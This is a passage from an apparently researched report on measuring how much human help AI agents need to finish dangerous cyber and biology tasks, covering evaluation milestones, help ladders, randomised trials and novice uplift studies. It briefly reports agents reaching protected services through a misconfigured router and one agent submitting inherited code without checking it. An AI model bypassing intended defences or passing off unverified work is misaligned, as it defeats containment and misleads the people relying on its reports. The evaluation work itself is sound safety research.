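Milestones can penalise an agent for finding a shortcut. An agent that finds the yearly usage on a summary page never totals the twelve bills, so it misses a milestone even though it is further ahead. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate sequence of milestones for each route, though they saw no alternative routes in the logs they checked by hand. Graders can also score only the results that every route must produce, and credit the earlier stages once the agent reaches a later one. This leaves fewer milestones, but each means the same thing in every run.

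Stronger models make the problem worse. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, so its designers could not list the steps in advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. On such a range, the evaluator can still define milestones by the state of the network, such as control of a given machine, and record whichever ones the agent reaches.

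Zero Energy also had an unplanned form of restart. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The successes are therefore good evidence about the inner network but weaker evidence about the outer defences, which the agents could bypass. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative because it started from a better position than AISI had intended.

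### Restarts that give too much away

The briefing for a clean restart can give away part of the task. One that reads "usage for the year is 3,100 units, and the price list includes a standing charge" supplies the fact that the pricing stage was meant to test. Even a briefing that contains only true results from earlier stages leaves out the less useful material the agent would have found. An agent that can finish from such a briefing might not have been able to pick out the useful results from its own notes. The saved environment can also reveal part of the solution if it contains an open file or an installed program that only the known solution would have needed.

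A briefing that contains only the needed results also reveals which findings matter. Evaluators can measure the effect of this leak by running the same restart with two briefings, one with only the results and one that mixes them with the irrelevant findings a real run would produce. If success falls sharply with the longer briefing, part of the agent's trouble is selecting what matters. If an unaided run has passed the milestone, the agent's own notes from that run are the fairest briefing, provided they contain no errors.

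Small errors in the starting state can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started five coding agents from work that another agent had declared complete but that still failed some hidden tests. On one set of tasks, the inherited work already passed a median of 98.4% of the tests, but the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch. (The researchers call starting from scratch a "Clean Start", which is not the same as a clean restart.) In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, though the agents could pass most of those tests when they did the whole task themselves. One agent reviewed the inherited changes, ran the tests that came with them, and submitted without changing any files.

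Li and colleagues use "acceptance bias" for an agent's tendency to take existing work as settled and not check it against the request. An agent would therefore probably leave a flaw in the evaluator's prepared state uncorrected, and its failure would look like inability at that stage. The same habit can lower conditional success in unaided runs, where an agent may build on its own earlier mistake. The study covers only coding agents and work by other agents, so it doesn't show how large that effect is.

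The saved state may also be an imperfect copy, as it was in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which imperfect restoration misled agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. In one, the cursor happened to be on a button for aligning text, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. In the other, a window covered the font menu, and the agent went on as if the menu were still open. Someone reading the logs would see careless mistakes in both cases, although the restored state had prompted them.

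Bang and colleagues count a state as restored only if the same later actions lead to the same outcome and the screens match, since comparing screenshots alone would miss differences such as a changed settings file. They first replay each successful run several times and keep only the runs that succeed every time, so that they don't mistake an unpredictable environment for a bad restoration. For a clean restart, the known solution can supply the later actions. If it works reliably from the original state but fails from the restored copy, the copy needs repair and the agent's failures from it should not be counted.

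## Counting the human help an agent needs to finish

A clean restart gives an agent correct versions of all its earlier results at once. A stalled agent would rarely need that much help, and might only need someone to type "continue". To find out how much help a failed run needed to finish, an evaluator can let the agent work until it stalls, give it the least help that gets it moving again, and record that help. Any human input after the run starts counts as an intervention.

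In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) noted that evaluations mostly covered two extremes, chatbots answering questions and agents working with no supervision. They cited a result in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's score on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%, and warned that leaving people out might lead evaluators to underestimate how useful agents are. They also conceded that tests with people are expensive and that the results depend on the helper's skill as well as the agent's, which is still a problem even though GPT-4 is long out of date.

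### A ladder of help

Before the first run, the evaluator writes down what counts as a stall, such as the agent giving up, asking for help, or taking 20 actions without reaching a new milestone. Without a written rule, an impatient helper will step in sooner than a patient one. The evaluator also sets a ladder of messages in advance, shown here for the tariff task.

| Rung | Help | Example | Adds subject knowledge? |
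|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt to go on | "Continue." | No |
| 2 | Report of a failure | "That command failed." | No |
| 3 | Reminder of something in the log | "You already have the total for March." | No |
| 4 | Choice among the agent's own options | "Use the second of your plans." | Sometimes |
| 5 | New subject information | "Add the standing charge." | Yes |

A run then goes like this:

1. The agent works alone until it stalls, and the evaluator saves the state.
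2. The helper sends a message from the lowest rung.
3. If the agent stalls again before it reaches a new milestone, the helper moves up one rung.
4. Once the agent reaches a new milestone, it works alone again, and the helper meets the next stall from the bottom of the ladder.
5. The run ends when the agent finishes, when help from the top rung fails, or when the helper has used up a preset number of messages.

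For each message, the helper records the rung, the exact words, the step at which the agent stalled, and the time spent reading and writing.

Telling the agent that its final answer is wrong gives it information, so the helper should do so only if the user in the threat scenario would have noticed the error. A programmer can see that a program crashes, for example, but a householder has no way of knowing that the agent picked the wrong tariff.

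Each rung also gives the agent another try, which can make useless help look necessary. Suppose any message, whatever its content, gives the agent a 30% chance of getting past an obstacle. In about 15% of stalls (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), the agent will fail after the first two messages and succeed after the third. The evaluator would then record that the agent needed a reminder, although the reminder's content made no difference. To check, the evaluator can restore the saved state and send "continue" several times, much like the unchanged reruns in a counterfactual test.

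### Why the total count misleads

Suppose one agent needs nine messages to finish the tariff task, all of them "continue" or "that command failed". Another needs only one message, "Add the standing charge". The first agent looks nine times as dependent on people if we count messages, but only it could help a user who knows nothing about tariffs.

A count also depends on how the helper divides up the help, since one long message can hold two reminders and a fact. Measuring the helper's time avoids that problem but has others, as an experiment in Minecraft shows. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that asks a person for advice after repeated failures. Ten experienced players advised it on 15 tasks. On the hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% with advice, and the advice took an average of 79 seconds in runs of about 21 minutes.

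In another version of the experiment, the player received only the agent's log of past actions. Success on the hard tasks was 68%, and the player spent 310 seconds. In the better version, a second language model questioned the player and turned the answers into a plan. Much of the help an agent seems to need may therefore result from a poor interface, and an attacker could build a better one.

The players' advice also mixed different kinds of help. Some of it was subject knowledge, such as the rule that only a pickaxe can mine stone. But when the agent was searching for wood in a desert, "get out of the desert" triggered a prepared manoeuvre that moved it forward for ten seconds. Wang, He and Lu report a single gain for all the advice combined. Running the same manoeuvre automatically after every stall would have shown how much of that gain required a person.

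A more useful summary is the share of runs the agent can finish with help up to each rung. The numbers below are invented and start from the earlier example, in which the agent finished 2 of 20 tariff runs without help.

| Most help allowed | Runs finished, of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Report of a failure | 4 |
| Reminder | 6 |
| Choice among the agent's options | 7 |
| New subject information | 19 |

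An attentive person who knew nothing about tariffs could have rescued about four runs. Someone who knew the subject could have rescued 17, so this agent's main problem is a lack of knowledge. If the reminder row had shown 18 runs, the agent's score of 2 would have been a very poor measure of its usefulness to novices. The table can still include the number of messages and the helper's time, because a novice may give up after telling the agent to continue 40 times.

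### Measuring help in bits

Information theory offers a way to put a size on the fourth rung. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Finding one option among eight takes three such questions, because each answer halves the number of options left. In general, if the agent would expect the helper to pick option i with probability pᵢ, the choice conveys on average

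H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_N log₂ p_N) bits

A helper's choice among N options conveys the most information on average, log₂ N bits, when all the options are equally likely. A choice among eight conveys at most 3 bits on average, and five such choices convey at most 15. If the agent already has a favourite that the helper picks 70% of the time, and the other seven options are equally likely, each choice conveys about 1.7 bits on average.

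The measure has a practical meaning. Replace the helper with a random picker, and the picker will match five choices among eight once in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, attempts. So if an agent finishes a task with probability P when a helper makes choices worth at most b bits, then with random choices it would finish with probability of at least

P / 2^b

If an agent finishes 90% of its runs when a person makes one choice between two options for it, it would finish at least 45% by tossing a coin instead, so it is close to working alone. With 15 bits of help, equal to 15 such choices, the guaranteed minimum from guessing is below 0.003%, which is too low to be useful.

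Trial and error can take much less work than that if the target tolerates mistakes and makes them visible. If the agent learns after each try whether it picked correctly, it needs at most eight tries per choice, or 40 in all.

The measure counts how many options a message rules out but doesn't account for what someone has to know to rule them out. Picking the best of eight leads on a software weakness, the kind of judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked, conveys at most 3 bits but may take an expert with years of practice. Anyone who can read could copy twelve forgotten bill totals back into the conversation, yet that message conveys up to 159 bits (12 × log₂ 10,000) if each total could be any four-digit number.

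The number of bits therefore limits how much of the solution could have come through the helper's choices, but it doesn't show who could have helped. To find that out, the evaluator can save the agent's options at each stall and ask novices and experts to choose from the same list. If only one of eight options works, random picks succeed 12.5% of the time. If novices choose correctly 60% of the time and experts 65%, the choice needs little subject knowledge, and an attentive novice can make it. If novices manage only 15%, the evaluator should count that choice as subject information, however few bits it carries.

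### Agents that do not ask

Counting how often an agent asks for help would give the wrong answer, although it would be simpler than using the stall rule. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Its benchmark has 300 tasks, half software engineering and half database queries. Annotators took tasks that strong models could usually solve and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of essential information in each. For example, one query asks for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, a language model that returns a stored answer if the question concerns one of these gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

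The table compares the agent's pass rate when it gets all the missing information at the start with its pass rate when it has to ask for it. Each pass rate covers three attempts per task. "Gaps found" is the share of gaps the agent asked about.

| Model | Queries: given everything | Queries: has to ask | Gaps found | Software: given everything | Software: has to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
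| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so small shortfalls compound, as they do over the steps of a long task. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each gap, independent of the others, it will find all four gaps in a four-gap task only 14% of the time.

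Counting questions would make GPT-5.3-Codex appear to need very little help, when it was failing because it filled the gaps with its own assumptions. Counting can also overstate the need, since only 26% of Opus 4.6's questions on the software tasks concerned a real gap. Trinh and colleagues account for both problems with an F1 score, which here combines the share of questions that concern a gap with the share of gaps found. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

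The helper can't avoid the problem by answering everything in advance, either. When Opus 4.6 had only the written description of the query tasks, without database access, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps appeared only during the work. The helper therefore has to watch for stalls and confident mistakes rather than wait for a question.

HiL-Bench measures an agent's judgement about asking for help, not the least help it would have needed to finish. Its simulated person never volunteers information, though a real one would. All the help is new information, but much of it concerns what the user wants, which even a novice can supply. Evaluators should record such facts separately from subject knowledge, or the top rung will make agents look more dependent on experts than they are. The models in the table are older than GPT-6 Astra, and Trinh and colleagues improved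 both the questions and the pass rate of a 32-billion-parameter model through further training. An agent's reluctance to ask is therefore a poor long-term safety margin.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

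OpenAI writes that these tasks "involved" interventions, not that they needed them, so a researcher may have stepped in when the agent would have recovered alone. The report does not define an intervention or describe how much help each one gave, so telling the agent to "continue" may count the same as a complete change of method. The helpers were AI researchers working on their own subject. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out failures that one more message might have turned into successes.

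The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks. This is a share of all tasks, whereas the September figure is a share of successes. If an agent finishes a share u of tasks alone, and a share f of all successes involved help, then the total success rate is

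u / (1 − f)

If u is 35% and f is 50%, the total would be 70%, so testing the agent alone would miss half of what the agent and researcher achieve together. The two figures cover different months and may rest on different definitions, so this is only an illustration.

The rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae also reports that some researchers find agents still lack "research taste". If so, some of the interventions were probably choices that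 take little information to state but need an expert to make.

Published tests on harmful tasks don't measure the least help that would have let a failed run finish, though they come close. Cybench's questions and AutoPenBench's human guide help the agent whether or not it is stuck, and UK AISI's cyber ranges score only the steps the agent completes without help. Other evaluations may have measured it, particularly inside AI companies, which don't publish all their tests.

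### How helpers distort the count

A helper who knows the solution can pass on expertise while appearing to add nothing. Suppose the agent has noted 200 facts from the suppliers' documents, and the helper says, "You noted a fixed daily fee on page 3." This only repeats the agent's own note, but choosing that note out of 200 conveys up to 7.6 bits of information, and a helper who had never heard of such fees would have had little reason to pick it. The record would then show the reminder as help any novice could give, even though it required knowledge of tariffs, and the agent would look more useful to novices than it is.

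To limit the bias, the evaluator should recruit helpers who are as skilled as the user in the threat scenario and withhold the solution from them, as with people who label logs. A second person can then check which rung each message belongs on. Even so, a recruited helper following a protocol will probably be more attentive than most real users, whose performance with a model is a separate question.

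Help that comes too early inflates the count by solving problems the agent would have solved itself, which makes the agent look less capable on its own than it is. If help comes too late, the run may fail. Wang, He and Lu varied the number of consecutive failures that their Minecraft agent had to exceed before it asked for advice. On the hard task of crafting a stone pickaxe, raising this limit from one to three cut the player's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%, but success fell sharply above three. On the simpler task of crafting a wooden sword, success stayed at 100% until the limit exceeded five.

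No single stall rule suits every task, so the evaluator can run the test with an early and a late rule and report both results. If the agent fails after late help, restoring the state saved before it got into trouble would show whether the delay caused the failure or the agent couldn't use the help.

### Random assignment of help

Some runs that recover after help would have recovered anyway. The evaluator can measure how many by leaving some stalls unaided, chosen at random. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, did something similar with tool calls. Each time an agent proposed a call, a virtual coin toss decided whether the call ran directly or went to a reviewer, which could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. For each kind of call, they then estimated

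effect of review = success rate after review − success rate after running directly

Because calls are chosen for review at random, agents that were about to recover turn up equally often in the reviewed and unreviewed groups. Unlike a counterfactual rerun, the method doesn't require the evaluator to restore an earlier state, which helps when the environment is hard to copy. One set of runs can also provide estimates for many kinds of call.

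The effect of reviews varied a good deal between kinds of tool call. In simulated customer service for a shop, reviews helped GPT-5 nano, a small model, when it proposed to cancel orders or change items, but the evidence was inconclusive for payment changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect was close to zero across all calls that only looked something up, but positive for looking up account details. In a simulated phone, the effect across all of GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls was 1.8 points (confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8), but for one of those tools, which converts a date into a timestamp, it was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

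Sawarni and colleagues looked at 49 groups of calls in the phone simulation and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect. The researchers recommend a separate trial of any group that looks promising. The reviewer was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, rather than a person. The tasks were harmless and fairly easy by 2026 standards.

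An evaluator could apply the same design to stalls, tossing a coin to decide whether the agent gets a reminder or only "continue". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14 of 20 runs finish after a reminder and 6 of 20 finish after "continue". The estimated effect of the reminder is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Without the second group, the evaluator would credit the reminder with the full 70% completion rate. The margin assumes one randomised stall per run, because stalls in the same run share its history and outcome.

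In Sawarni and colleagues' design, an agent that got no review at one call might get one at the next, so the simplest estimate measures the value of a review when more may follow. To find the least help an agent needs, the evaluator wants to know whether one message would have been enough on its own. Sawarni and colleagues also estimate the effect of a review with no help afterwards, but doing so from the same runs requires extra assumptions about how the effect depends on the agent's history. An evaluator with few tasks can avoid those assumptions by helping the agent once, at a randomly chosen stall, and then leaving it alone.

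## Which weaknesses a human partner can make up for

A helper who follows a protocol watches for stalls and has a message ready. A real user has to notice that something is wrong, know what to do about it, and act before the error spoils later steps. If the user can do all three, the weakness no longer limits what the person and the agent can achieve together.

A human partner can probably make up for failed execution easily. When an agent repeats a command or stops halfway, the problem is easy to see in its log, and a sentence or two from the partner is often enough to get it moving again. The partner can also do things the agent can't, such as clicking through a window or fetching a blocked file.

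Human partners have weaknesses that limit how much they can help. Novices cannot tell when subject content is wrong. People also make mistakes, which compound over a long task as the agent's do. Checking takes time, and an attacker who has to watch every run loses much of the speed and scale that an agent offers.

The hypothetical agent in the earlier example errs at 3% of its steps and so finishes 38% of its 32-step runs. Suppose two-thirds of its errors are slips anyone could spot (2% of steps) and one-third are errors about the subject (1%).

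| Partner | Slips repaired | Subject errors repaired | New errors the partner adds | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | 38% |
| Expert | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | None | 91% |
| Careful novice | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | None | 70% |
| Less careful novice | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | At 1% of steps | 51% |
| Careless novice | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | At 2% of steps | 37% |

The novice removes errors at 1.9% of steps, so a novice who also added errors at that rate would provide no net benefit. The dispute is therefore partly about whether real people catch more errors than they cause.

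### Hacking competitions with AI partners

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour competition on a university campus. They gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant built on Claude models and recorded how people used it. They also ran autonomous agents with the same models on the same 17 new challenges.

The strongest agent solved 12 challenges alone in about four hours of running time, for about $95, which would have put it second among the human teams. Its developers then reran it on the five challenges it had failed, while a person watched and occasionally stepped in. The two together solved two more, enough for first place.

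On one of the two tasks, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to start a program that needed a display on a machine that had none. The person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to read more of the code, and the agent did the rest of the work.

This is good evidence that a few messages can help a capable agent complete a task it had failed, but weaker evidence that a novice could provide that help. Anyone could have supplied the file, and many people would have noticed the loop. Knowing that the program could be studied without running it takes some experience, which this person had. The developers also knew in advance which challenges the agent had failed. The agent had already tried each challenge up to three times, but Tang and colleagues report no further unaided attempts to compare with the assisted ones.

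The competitors' logs support the other side of the dispute. Players typically ran whatever the assistant suggested and sent back the output after a median of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. The challenge author reviewed six of the logs and found players with little hacking expertise stuck in the same dead ends as the autonomous agents. A partner who only passes text back and forth is unlikely to catch an error.

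Players with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for players with less. But Tang and colleagues measured experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI. This measure partly reflects past success at hacking, so the gap can't be attributed to better prompting alone.

Among players with little hacking knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of players with neither hacking nor AI experience solved at most one challenge. One complete beginner solved several by asking the assistant to explain concepts and using the answers in the next task. The player later said the biggest obstacle had been not knowing what to ask. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a novice learner with an AI agent and likewise concludes that the agent lowers the entry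 barrier by giving the work a structure. Its benchmark is people who attempted a national competition, so it cannot separate the agent's help from the learner's practice.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of dividing the work between students and AI, using results from a 2025 student competition with 22 teams and 16 challenges. The 17 teams that worked with a model through conversation and ran the tools themselves solved 2.7 challenges on average. The two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined an agent with selective human help averaged 7.7.

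Teams that gave an agent occasional help did better on average than teams in which a person carried out every step, but Xi and colleagues warn against treating the gap as an effect of autonomy. Three teams are too few for a reliable average, and more skilled teams may have been more likely to build agents. The averages also leave out teams that solved nothing.

They found the same passivity as Tang and colleagues. In 29 of 48 conversations, the person left both finding the flaw and planning the solution to the model, and the person validated something in only 19. A language model assigned these labels, and two human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked.

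Neither competition tested how many agents one person can look after. At the rate of advice in Wang, He and Lu's Minecraft experiment, 79 seconds per 21-minute run, one player could in principle have served 16 agents, if their calls for help never overlapped. Reading every command before it runs would take far longer than giving occasional advice. The need for supervision would be a bottleneck for an attacker who wants to attack thousands of targets at once, but it matters little to one who needs a single success and can supervise one agent.

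### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of novices doing laboratory work with AI. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Together the tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet.

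Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, the trial's main endpoint, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with either a large loss or a large gain in the AI group.

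Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues then added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

Other results also favored the AI group. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the last four tasks, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. On growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

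The main result puts an upper limit on uplift but does not prove there was none. The trial's intervals exclude a fivefold improvement for these novices and models, but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose 2026 paper defines the uplift ratio, recommend planning such trials around the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example.

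The trial is evidence against the assumption that a knowledgeable model needs only a person to do the physical work. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the participants did the physical work. Yet about 19 in 20 people in each group failed to finish the core tasks. AI seems to have helped people start a procedure and get further through it, but not enough for many of them to finish.

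Much of the gap seems to come from the physical setting. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who used models of the same generation for biology tasks on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. If one in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would have succeeded with the model. The studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison with the laboratory is only rough.

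The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Participants used the models as chat assistants after four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. No participant worked in a team or with an expert. The researchers also set up the laboratory and supplied the materials, which a real novice would have to arrange. They caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better interfaces and automated laboratory tools could change them.

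### The weaknesses one by one

The table gives the usual answer for each weakness. "Novice" means an attentive person who can use a computer but has no training in the subject.

| Weakness | What the partner must notice | What the partner must do | Could a novice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | An error message, or a tool that gets nowhere | Report the error, install a program or do the step by hand | Usually |
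| Lost context | Repeated work, or a contradiction of an earlier result | Put the earlier result back in view | Yes, with the log |
| Looping | The same action failing again and again | Stop it and suggest another approach | Can stop it, may not know what to suggest |
| Giving up early | A halt with budget left | Tell it to go on, or start a fresh run | Yes |
| Poor long-range planning | Activity that brings the goal no closer | Choose a better route | Rarely |
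| Failure to check results | A claim of success without a test | Run a test, or ask for one | If the result is easy to see |
| Confident factual error | A fluent statement that is false | Find and supply the right fact | Rarely, unless a source or test exposes it |
| Missing tacit skill | Correct instructions that produce bad results | Practise, or find someone trained | Partly, given weeks |
| Inability to act physically | Work that has to happen away from the computer | Do it, with the right equipment and materials | Only with access to them |

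Tool errors are the easiest weakness for a human partner to make up for because the tool usually reports them. In the robot experiments, a person passed error messages back to o4-mini without having to diagnose them. Helping is harder when a tool works as designed but cannot do what the task requires, because the partner has to realise that the tool is the problem. That takes some familiarity with computers. One agent in the campus competition, for example, failed both web challenges because its network tool could not hold an interactive session.

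A partner who reads the log needs little skill to make up for an agent's lost context. Tang and colleagues often saw agents running Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, reread the instructions and start again, discarding what they had found. Anyone could have pasted those findings back. But people lose context too. In a chat, the model receives only what the person sends, and a lower-scoring team sent command output with much less explanation than a high-scoring team did.

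An agent can get stuck by repeating itself or by pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long. METR classes the first as spurious and the second as a tradeoff, since an agent told to give up sooner would do worse on tasks that need persistence. A novice can spot the same command failing ten times, but only a partner who knows what progress would look like can see that ten different commands all belong to one hopeless approach.

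When an agent gives up early, its human partner often only has to tell it to "continue", but asking again is not always enough. Players with little expertise often resubmitted a whole challenge in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for their tasks overall. The repetition may not be the cause, since they may have done it mainly on the hardest challenges. Starting a new conversation is still more likely to work, because the model would no longer see its earlier wrong answers.

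Human partners differ most in how well they can help with planning. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents were weakest on challenges that required unusual discoveries and adapting over a long run. A novice can see that an agent isn't making progress but usually can't suggest a better approach. Results on reverse engineering challenges (working out how a compiled program functions) hint at what skilled guidance adds. In Xi and colleagues' competition, autonomous agents solved none of these challenges, teams working by conversation solved 12%, and teams that combined an agent with selective help solved 44%. The groups were tiny, but Tang and colleagues also found that people did better than agents in this category.

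Whether a partner can make up for missing checks depends on the task. A hacking competition accepts or rejects each answer, so even a beginner knows when the agent is wrong. In the laboratory trial, participants could send in the DNA they had assembled and learn within 24 hours whether its sequence was right. If it was wrong, they did not learn why. The AI group was behind on only one tracked step, which was finishing this task.

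Confident factual errors are the hardest for a novice to make up for, because nothing looks wrong. In the trial, models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next.

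An agent may give a wrong sequence because it lacks knowledge or because it miscopies a long string of letters. A developer would want to know which, because the fixes differ. The cause makes no difference to a novice, since the wrong sequence looks equally plausible either way. Some execution errors are therefore as hard for a novice to make up for as missing knowledge, and an evaluator should ask whether a novice could notice the error before assuming that anyone could fix it.

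Tacit skill was less of a barrier than one might expect. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging the cells' health by eye, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it within the eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn these skills better by watching than by reading.

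An AI agent's inability to do physical work is the one weakness that almost any partner can make up for in principle but many cannot in practice. The trial's participants already had a laboratory, which many partners would not. This weakness rarely matters in cyber operations because, as CSIS points out, entire operations take place online.

### Why the partner's skill changes the answer

Older research on people working with AI explains part of this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread, but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

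The direction depended on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

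The review's explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at the task sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with newer models, which often scored higher alone than the novices they were assisting.

This research is limited evidence about agents because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and most tasks offered a fixed set of answers. The review also left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, which are the tasks that matter most for an agent that fails every run.

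A novice who drags the AI's performance down is not a safety margin, either. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 paper separates uplift from synergy, for which it gives another ratio:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

Here AI is the model's solo performance, and S is above 1 only if the pair beats both the human alone and the model alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices alone succeed 5% of the time, the agent alone 40% and the pair 30%. S is 0.75, so the novice lowers the agent's success rate, but uplift is still sixfold. A novice who let the agent work alone would succeed eight times as often as an unaided one. An evaluator should therefore credit the novice with the pair's score or the agent's own, whichever is higher.

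A partner's subject expertise and experience with AI both matter. An expert brings facts, a sense of which leads are promising and the confidence to reject a suggestion. Someone who has used AI a great deal may bring none of these but will describe the problem fully and ask for explanations. Tang and colleagues found that each kind of experience helped, and the highest scorers reported both. Test participants should match the user in the threat scenario in both subject expertise and AI experience. A trial with people new to AI may understate what a practised AI user with the same lack of subject knowledge could do.

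### What changes as agents improve

Better agents make fewer slips, so a partner who can only repair slips becomes less useful. For example, if a better scaffold cuts the 32-step agent's slips from 2% of steps to 0.2% and leaves its subject errors at 1%, the partner has about a tenth as many slips to repair and still can't fix the subject errors.

| Partner | Runs finished before | Runs finished after |
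|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 68% |
| Careful novice | 70% | 74% |
| Expert | 91% | 96% |

The novice's contribution shrinks from 32 points to 6, while the expert still adds 28. Even so, a novice working with the agent can achieve slightly more than before. If the next model also halved the subject errors, novices would gain much more, because they could not repair those errors themselves.

Better models could also make the human partner's job harder. A model that rarely makes obvious mistakes gives the user less reason to look closely, and players in the campus competition were already accepting nearly everything. Faster agents produce more log output than anyone can follow. But a better model can make up for the person's weaknesses by asking for details missing from a request or explaining why a step matters, as the assistant did for the beginner who solved several challenges.

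Evidence about human partners goes out of date as models change. In the laboratory trial, wrong sequences were among the main errors that novices could not detect. By 2026, several agents scored well above the expert average on Liu and colleagues' test of planning DNA assembly. That test covers only one step, done on a computer, and nobody has published a repeat of the laboratory trial with such agents. But a safety argument that relies on wrong sequences misleading novices holds only for models that still produce them.

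## Writing up the finding, with a worked example

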